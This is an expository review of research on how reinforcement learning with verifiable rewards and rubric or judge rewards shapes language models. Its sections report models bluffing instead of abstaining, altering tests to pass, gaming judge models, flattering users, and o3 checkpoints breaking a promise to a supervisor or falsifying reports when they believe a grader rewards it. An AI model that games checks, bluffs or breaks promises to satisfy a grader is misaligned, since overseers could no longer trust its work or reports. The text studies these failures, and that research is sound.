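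The number of parameters that change has proved a poor guide. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning sometimes changed as few as 5% of them, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that it changes fewer than SFT at bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. But Shenfeld's team attribute the effect to rounding, since very small updates in that format leave a parameter unchanged. When they repeated the training at higher precision, the sparsity vanished and the model performed identically. In Nguyen's figures, one SFT model left 69.5% of its parameters unchanged, a larger share than in two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, yet it was the furthest of all the models from its straight-line approximation.

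Researchers who have looked inside trained models disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no detectable role early in training but a clear one by the end. Both could be right, since a model might gain a few new features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors. Thirteen features are few, but they are evidence against the idea that RLVR only reweights what the model already has.

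### Skill and bias as separate disputes

The condition on reward suggests that errors of ability and errors of disposition will respond differently to training. A model that divides savings by monthly costs incorrectly will make similar mistakes in word problems, where they lose marks, so training directly rewards correct division. Failures of effort may also improve if training makes a model reason for longer by default. But training on word problems doesn't penalise a model for praising a plan after finding a flaw in it. Better reasoning may even make that praise more persuasive, which is close to Ord's concern.

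The local view and its opponents therefore disagree on two factual questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is whether skill at open-ended tasks improves along with skill at checkable ones. A strict local view predicts little or no open-ended improvement from RLVR, Ord predicts improvement that levels off early, and Anthropic's essay leans towards continued improvement. In a controlled comparison, Yin and colleagues found that RLVR's gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from a learned reward model, which fits Ord's prediction at small scale.

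The other dispute is whether known biases shrink. The calculations predict that biases will shrink if they lower scores on checked tasks. For biases such as flattery, they predict no consistent direction of change, so one model might flatter less after training and another might flatter more. If measurements showed that sycophancy fell in nearly every model after RLVR, even though flattery could not lower scores on the training problems, that would be strong evidence that correction spreads beyond the errors that the reward penalizes.

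## The case that training on checked tasks creates errors elsewhere

The third, more pessimistic view is that RLVR does harm outside the checked tasks. In terms of shared parameters, its proponents expect a positive overlap for certain errors, which they think can be identified from the reward. The best-studied of these errors is bluffing, or giving a definite answer when the accurate reply would be "I don't know".

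### When guessing pays

An ordinary checker scores a right answer 1 and everything else 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of guessing right scores $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score however small $p$ is, as it does for a student in a multiple-choice exam with no deductions for mistakes.

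Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$. A guess now earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses $c$ otherwise, so it beats abstaining when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right above which guessing pays | Average reward for a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.125 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
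| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 |

Under GRPO, this incentive to guess shapes what the model learns. Suppose eight attempts at a hard question include one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two answers of "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, the lucky guess has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each. The six guesses average +0.13, so training favours guessing over saying "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the advantages become +2.12 for the lucky guess, −0.71 for each wrong guess and +0.71 for each "I don't know". The guesses then average −0.24, so training favours saying "I don't know".

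Giving credit for abstaining is equivalent to deducting marks for wrong answers. If a right answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets $-c$, then adding $c$ to every mark and dividing by $1+c$ changes the marks to 1, $c/(1+c)$ and 0. A penalty of 1 is therefore equivalent to half a mark for "I don't know". GRPO standardises the marks within each group, so it makes identical updates under both schemes.

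A model trained without credit for saying that a question can't be answered may learn to always give an answer, even on open-ended tasks. If a user asks whether a restaurant will be profitable by spring without giving the rent or the location, a good adviser would say that nobody could tell from that information. A model with a strong habit of answering might invent plausible figures and give a forecast.

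### What happens to "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number. One model declined to answer 30% of these word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which was factual rather than mathematical.

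Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *AbstentionBench*, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, such as how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't mentioned its weight. They tested Tülu 3 after each stage of training. SFT and preference training mostly made the model better at abstaining when it should, except when the question left out essential context. RLVR then made it worse at abstaining. The study's best-known figure, an average fall of 24%, is weaker evidence about RLVR because it comes from two reasoning models that learned by imitating worked examples.

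These models could sometimes see the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, and that they abstained more often when a general instruction described when to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, likewise concludes that models can represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. Much of the bluffing is therefore an error of disposition, although Kirichenko's team doubt that an instruction can give models the underlying ability to reason about uncertainty.

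None of these studies covers models released after 2025, and developers may have changed their rewards since then. The incentive to guess remains wherever a checker gives no credit for "I don't know", but the size of the effect in current models is unclear.

### How much depends on the measurement

Some of the reported harm could also come from how researchers measured it. Shi's team counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" where the checker looks for an answer, so a reply that explained in other words what was missing would not count. Kirichenko's team used a judge model, which could recognise other wordings but agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Since these methods have different weaknesses and both teams found that models refused less often after RLVR, the drop is probably real.

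*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), is mainly about the opposite distortion, in which bluffing makes the benefits of RLVR look larger. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 4 of the extra 40 right. Its wrong answers have risen from 15 to 51, but a table that reports only accuracy will show an improvement from 45% to 49%.

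To separate the two effects, Tu and colleagues compared models on the factual questions that each of them had attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right:

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
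| Same size, imitating reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

All the reasoning models abstain much less, so that part of the harm remains under a fairer comparison. Calibration did not worsen in all of them. The 14-billion-parameter models became more overconfident, but R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated than V3. R1's training also included SFT and preference rewards, so the improvement may not be due to RLVR. The shared questions also exclude those that only R1 attempted, and Tu's team say its accuracy on those was modest.

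In the second row of the table, a model that had only imitated reasoning examples abstained as rarely as the one trained with reinforcement learning, which further complicates the case against RLVR. Tu and colleagues accordingly call the costs "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". But the examples came from R1, so imitation might have passed on a tendency that R1 acquired from checked rewards.

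### Rewards for admitting doubt

If the reward causes the bluffing, changing the reward should reduce it. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The model whose refusals had fallen to 8% then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all the new training problems were mathematical. Three of the four models responded strongly, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

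This is good evidence that a disposition can transfer from checked tasks to unchecked ones. It supports the pessimists' account of the mechanism, since a habit learned in mathematics affected answers elsewhere, but it also shows that corrections can transfer in the same way. The same model's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell modestly, from 90% to 85%. With half the problems unanswerable, the losses were larger, and one model's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

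There are two reasons for caution about the 99%. First, all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the model might also have started to decline factual questions that it could have answered. Second, the new reward teaches a model to recognise questions without an answer, not the limits of its own knowledge. On an answerable problem that is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns 0, while a guess might earn 1.

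A penalty for wrong answers deals with that second case, and a reward for calibrated confidence goes further. The developer asks the model for an answer and a probability $q$ that it is right, then deducts $(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. Forecasters have long used this rule, called the Brier score. A model that is right 30% of the time loses 0.57 on average if it says it is 90% sure, and 0.21 if it says 30%. The model minimizes its average loss by stating its true chance of being right.

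Such a reward still needs a checker to determine which answers are right. It would directly train a model to state its confidence honestly about integrals, but the model would do the same about restaurants only if the training transferred. The results from Shi's team make that transfer plausible, but they don't show that it extends from plainly unanswerable questions to matters of judgment.

### Bluffs that a checker cannot catch

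Models are rewarded for some claims because no checker can refute them. Tests can show that a program is wrong by finding an input on which it fails, but passing every test does not show that the program is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when such a reward will teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. The model receives a reward of $b$ for answering "correct", which is not checked, and $r$ for an input that exposes a bug.

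On a buggy function, the false claim earns $b$ for certain. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding a working input. Training should therefore favor bluffing when $b>pr$ and honesty when $pr>b$. One of the code models had a success rate of 73.5% before reinforcement learning. If a working input earned 1.25 times as much as the unchecked claim, an honest attempt by this model would earn only $0.92b$ on average, less than bluffing. For training to favor honesty, a working input would have to earn at least 1.36 times as much as the claim.

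Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, using two code models, logic puzzles of varying difficulty and grade-school mathematics with the option of abstaining. They define collapse as giving an honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. In six of the seven conditions, they found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed. Several of these results rest on a single run, and no model had more than about 4 billion parameters, but the prediction used no fitted constants.

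On the grade-school problems, "I don't know" had a guaranteed score, so the risk was that the model would abstain too much. It answered about 70% of the problems correctly, and the threshold $c/(1+c)$ implies that a penalty above 2.3 should make abstaining score better on average than answering. The model kept answering in the only run with a penalty of about 3, but it ended up answering almost nothing in both runs with a penalty of about 9. A developer who penalizes mistakes too severely can therefore replace bluffing with abstention on questions the model could answer correctly.

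The "race" of the title occurs when $pr/b$ is just below 1. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer, but practice makes the remaining ones more successful. If $p$ rises enough before honest attempts disappear, honesty recovers. To test this explanation, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more reward for better attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest or recovered, and all nine with the lottery collapsed.

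The experiments also measured overlap. Training on correct functions, where "correct" is the right verdict, made models more likely to call buggy functions correct too. In one of the logic-puzzle models, an update from one kind of puzzle shifted the verdict on the other kind about as much as on its own. As a result, models in runs just above the threshold often became less honest before they improved. On code, at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

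Setting the reward for honesty too high caused the reverse problem. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct functions that the two code models recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% and from 74% to 52% by the end of training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for honesty and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen, which worked well on the harder logic puzzles.

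The reward changed what the collapsed models reported, but their internal activations still largely distinguished true cases from false ones. For the easier logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's activations before reinforcement learning. When they applied the same classifier to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of true and false cases correctly 92–99% of the time.

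### When the checker is faulty

A checker can also accept work that it should reject. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research trained with RLVR on coding problems. The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and both models learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems.

Such shortcuts can begin as rare accidents. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a hard problem and the checker always accepts it, while 4% of the honest attempts succeed. Of every 1,000 attempts, 10 pass by the shortcut and about 40 pass honestly. Under the idealised conditions that Shenfeld's team analysed, training keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions, so the shortcut would end up in about 20% of attempts. If no honest attempt succeeded, the shortcut would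 end up in every attempt. Faulty checkers therefore do the most damage on the hardest problems, where the fewest honest attempts succeed.

The same thing happens when tests reject correct solutions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) deliberately uses such tests to study reward hacking. Its training environment has 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a model can pass only by cheating. The paper uses a repaired version, without the loopholes, to train control models that don't cheat.

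Developers should be able to answer this part of the pessimistic case for any flaw they know about, by correcting the tests and putting them out of the model's reach. Flaws that nobody has noticed are harder to remove, because a higher score looks the same whether it comes from skill or from a shortcut. Replacing the tests with a judge model would not remove the problem, since models can learn to game judges too.

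Cheating also makes it difficult to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show which stage of training caused the cheating.

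### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Højmark's team cite experiments in which the effects of reward hacking spread beyond the environments with faulty checkers, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Training models on open reward hacking made them misbehave more often on prompts unlike those in training. The team's explanation is that a model rewarded for obvious cheating learns to treat getting the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing what the developer wanted, and that this lesson applies well beyond coding.

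If that explanation is right, the effect of training should depend on whether the model's instructions forbid or allow the shortcut. A remedy called inoculation prompting relies on this. During training, the developer adds a sentence inviting the shortcut to the model's instructions, then removes it before using the model. Taking the shortcut then counts as following instructions, so training need not teach the model to disobey them.

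In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers used SFT to train a model only on answers that gamed their tests. With two of the four invitations tested, the model still did better at the real task than before training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar separation under RLVR. Two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the added sentence.

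Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite research suggesting that common fixes can leave bad behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. A model that almost never misbehaves without the added sentence could still misbehave often with a similar one. How a model receives the message also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* reports a failed attempt to prevent the wider misbehaviour by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

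### Attention to the grader

Even a flawless checker might train a model to pursue the wrong goal. A model that tries to do what its user wants and one that tries to do what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model doesn't have to cheat, and a model can cheat out of narrow habit without representing a grader.

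*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, describes a user asking a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for effect, and a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test, so they needed a way to change the model's beliefs without using the prompt.

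The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows a model acting on the preferences. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks. If the model follows the grader's preference over the users', the first copy will use double marks more often than the second, and the difference between the two rates measures how strongly the model favors the grader.

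The documents needed to put the two parties in conflict. When they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that favoured users looked the same as one that favoured the grader. The team checked the improved method on three models, each trained to favour one of the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in every case on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to favour users still slightly favoured the grader.

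They applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints' preference for the grader's side grew as training went on. Preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

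The experiment on honesty is more worrying. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
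|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. The experiment showed that it would stop if it thought the grader cared about honesty, even when it thought the company's leaders did not. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

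Reward hacking appears to strengthen this tendency. On short Python tasks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned the shortcuts that the cheating models had learned, so the difference suggests a broader tendency to try to satisfy the grader.

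The rising trend comes from a single training run, and OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the effect before release. The team also had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. The team is pessimistic about safety training as a remedy. A model that looks for what the grader wants will get full marks in training that rewards honesty, and those marks don't show whether it would stay honest without a grader.

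Nearly all of these measurements involve short coding tasks, where signs of a grader are common. A request for advice about a restaurant contains no tests, and a model may not consider graders there. If it does, its advice will depend on what it predicts they reward, and predicting that they favour satisfied users could lead it to flatter. Opinion sycophancy rose during the final training stage of OLMo 3, an open model, but the rise could have other causes. The method that Højmark's team developed could directly test whether predictions about graders cause flattery, using one set of documents in which graders of advice reward encouragement and users want candour, and another in which these preferences are reversed.

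## The case that judge models and written criteria can correct the rest

People who hold the fourth view think that the line between checked and open-ended tasks depends on which graders exist, and that better graders will move it. A program can't tell whether a reply about a restaurant dealt with the user's savings, but a language model can read the reply and judge. Once a developer turns that judgment into a number, GRPO can use it as it uses a checker's mark. The available methods differ mainly in how much they still rely on someone knowing a right answer.

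### Comparing an answer with a known one

The smallest change to RLVR is to keep the answer key and replace only the program that checks answers against it. A rule-based matcher may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and it is even less reliable with sentences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that rule-based matchers recognise 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35–58% on general science questions.

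In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare each free-form answer with a reference answer and give a graded reward instead of a pass or fail. The reference answers came from experts, web users and other models. Using a grader with 7 billion parameters, they trained a model of the same size that beat a general assistant ten times larger by 8.6%, and the gains carried over to seven benchmarks outside the training data.

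Another method, RLPR, needs a reference answer but no separate grader. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the average probability that the model itself then gives to the words of the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "four months". If the reasoning divides the savings by the monthly costs, the model might give the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.85. If the reasoning ignores the savings, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.40. According to Gupta and Joshi, this score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model-based grader and 61% for a rule. But probability rewards still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

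Graders that are language models tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of the correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judge models approve an answer that consists only of a colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted that phrase as a correct answer even though it had the reference answer to compare.

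### Scoring an answer against written criteria

When many answers would be good, a developer can instead write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train on rubrics. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

They start with a question and a reference answer, and a strong model turns the reference into 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can assess one at a time. One medical question gives a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours. Its rubric requires the standard formula, a recommendation of about 150 units, and an explanation of why the doctor should not give the full 780 units at once. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight $w_j$: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if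 it describes a pitfall to avoid. The model in training samples 16 answers to the question, and a judge model decides for each answer whether it meets criterion $j$ ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and GRPO compares the 16 rewards as usual. RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check.

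A small rubric for the restaurant question might give three answers these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the savings would last four months | 1.0 | met | not met | met |
| Estimates when the restaurant would cover its costs | 0.7 | met | not met | met |
| Suggests a trial that keeps the salary | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
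| Acknowledges why the user wants the change | 0.3 | not met | met | met |
| Avoids promising success | 0.9 | met | not met | met |
| **Reward** | 3.6 in total | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

If two of the model's eight answers are like the candid one and six are like the flattering one, GRPO reinforces the candid answers exactly as strongly as it reinforced the correct ones in the earlier mathematical example. The rubric supplies the training signal that the restaurant question lacked. But the long answer would still get full marks if it included a baseless estimate that the restaurant will cover its costs in six weeks, because the criterion requires an estimate but not an accurate one.

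Gunjal's team tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
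| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the weights. The gap of about four points between the two kinds of model-written rubric shows that the method still uses known answers. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for individual questions.

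In science, rubric training beat the plain judge by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. This gain is smaller but in one way more convincing, because the questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o mini both provided the training rewards and marked the test, so any tendency to give too much credit would have raised both the rewards and the test scores. Rubrics can also work alongside checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

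### Grading by principles and preferences

Nobody can write a reference answer or a rubric for every request. Reward models can score any answer, but they learn from people's preferences and so acquire people's biases. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some human comparisons of answers with a model's. The judge model reads two answers and a written principle, such as one about honesty, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace rubric rewards to this method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Constitutional AI used one set of principles for every task, whereas a rubric is specific to a single question.

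OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason over a written policy before it answers. A policy might require the model to state the largest financial risk before offering any encouragement. That clause would cover questions about restaurants, mortgages and early retirement, and the model could apply it to cases the policy's writers never considered. But somebody has to decide whether a particular answer complies. If a judge model decides, training enforces that model's interpretation of the policy.

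Developers have their own reasons to look beyond human preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed lapses in its models' behaviour on giving short-term preference signals too much weight. They see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules or by other models, which could avoid the biases of human raters. Whether a judge model avoids those biases depends on how it was trained, since one that has gone through preference training may share the raters' liking for agreement.

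In the summer of 2025, rumours spread that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a grader that would let reinforcement learning work in every domain. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, written when GPT-5.4 was among OpenAI's latest models, reports that OpenAI had released nothing concrete. OpenAI may have used such a grader internally or released one since, but the published research does not suggest that anyone has solved the general problem. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers research up to September 2026, found no remedy that researchers had shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable grading errors at once.

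### How a biased score increases flattery

All these methods produce a score, and training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira and colleagues work out when this makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's stated false belief. They had preference training in mind, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But their first results don't depend on how the score is produced, so they apply equally to a rubric or to a judge with a list of principles.

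The training objective in the first section, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, has an exact solution. Let $s$ be the strength of optimisation, which is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\beta$. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{s r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Let $p$ be the share of sycophantic answers before training, $m_1$ the average of $e^{s r}$ over those answers and $m_0$ its average over the rest. The share after training is

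$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, which happens when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. More generally, the theorem behind this formula shows that the change in any behaviour has the same sign as the covariance between that behaviour and the weight $e^{s r}$ in the original model's answers.

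Because the weight is exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose 30% of a model's answers about the restaurant flatter the user. Grader A gives every flattering answer 1 and every candid one 0. Grader B gives every candid answer 1 and most flattering ones 0, but gives 4 to one flattering answer in twenty, perhaps because it is especially eloquent.

| Strength of optimisation | Flattering share with grader A | Flattering share with grader B |
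|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 26% |
| 1 | 54% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 90% |

Grader B gives candid answers five times the average score of flattering ones, and gentle training with it reduces flattery. Stronger training reverses the effect and produces more flattery than training with grader A. A developer who checked only the average scores or the early results would approve grader B.

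The same thing happens without further training if a developer samples many answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. *Chasing the Tail* also traces the problem to the highest-scoring answers, where rewards fail to separate excellent answers from merely great ones. In its experiments, rubrics that focus on these distinctions substantially reduced the harm from optimising too hard, which gives the fourth view some support.

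Shapira's team also trace the bias to the people who compare answers. A reward model that can represent people's preferences exactly scores agreement higher on average when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are above zero. That average can be negative even when raters usually choose the agreeing answer. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and that in the tenth pair the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which average −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher on average.

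To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those questions and fell on the rest. Preference rewards therefore reduced this kind of sycophancy more often than they increased it. All the questions had a known answer, so the results may understate the problem for advice, where there is no known answer to count against agreeing with the user.

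The theory also suggests subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest amount that stops sycophancy from rising is $\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$, or zero if that is negative. For grader A it is 1, which cancels the grader's preference, and for grader B at a strength of 2 it is about 1.5. Shapira's team did not test this exact penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the researchers warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors too. With a business plan, it is often unclear whether the user's belief is false.

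### When scores rise and quality falls

Scale AI's later experiments show that when training against a rubric continues for a long time, the training judge's score can keep rising after a stronger judge's score has started to fall. For *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, grade the same answers to unfamiliar test questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

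A judge that is merely strict or lenient would shift a whole curve up or down, but would not make one curve fall while the other rises. Changes in the model's answers also fit the explanation, since late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Many rubrics contained generic criteria such as "well-organized", so one template could earn marks on every question, whatever the content.

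The remedy is to score each question on a random part of its rubric. At every step the team dropped 30–50% of the criteria, dropping the same ones for every answer to a question so that GRPO could compare the answers fairly. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then gets no credit on steps that omit that criterion. With half the criteria dropped, the average score from the stronger judge late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, both are missing on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping them together removes the requirement on half of the steps.

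Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than dropout did late in training. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training judge's score doesn't show the decline and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its context, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the true score in all four of their main runs.

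Better judges help a good deal. Mahmoud's team compared two judges, GPT-4o mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. Among criteria for which the model in training had just begun to earn credit, they measured the share where the whole panel rejected that credit. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the exact point.

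Even accurate judging did not make the answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it graded by the rubric. When it compared the answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

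Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the balance of the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention but hard to foresee every way it could mislead, as with the invented six-week estimate in the restaurant example. Gunjal's team had already found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the result, perhaps because the model that wrote those criteria could not anticipate the important mistakes.

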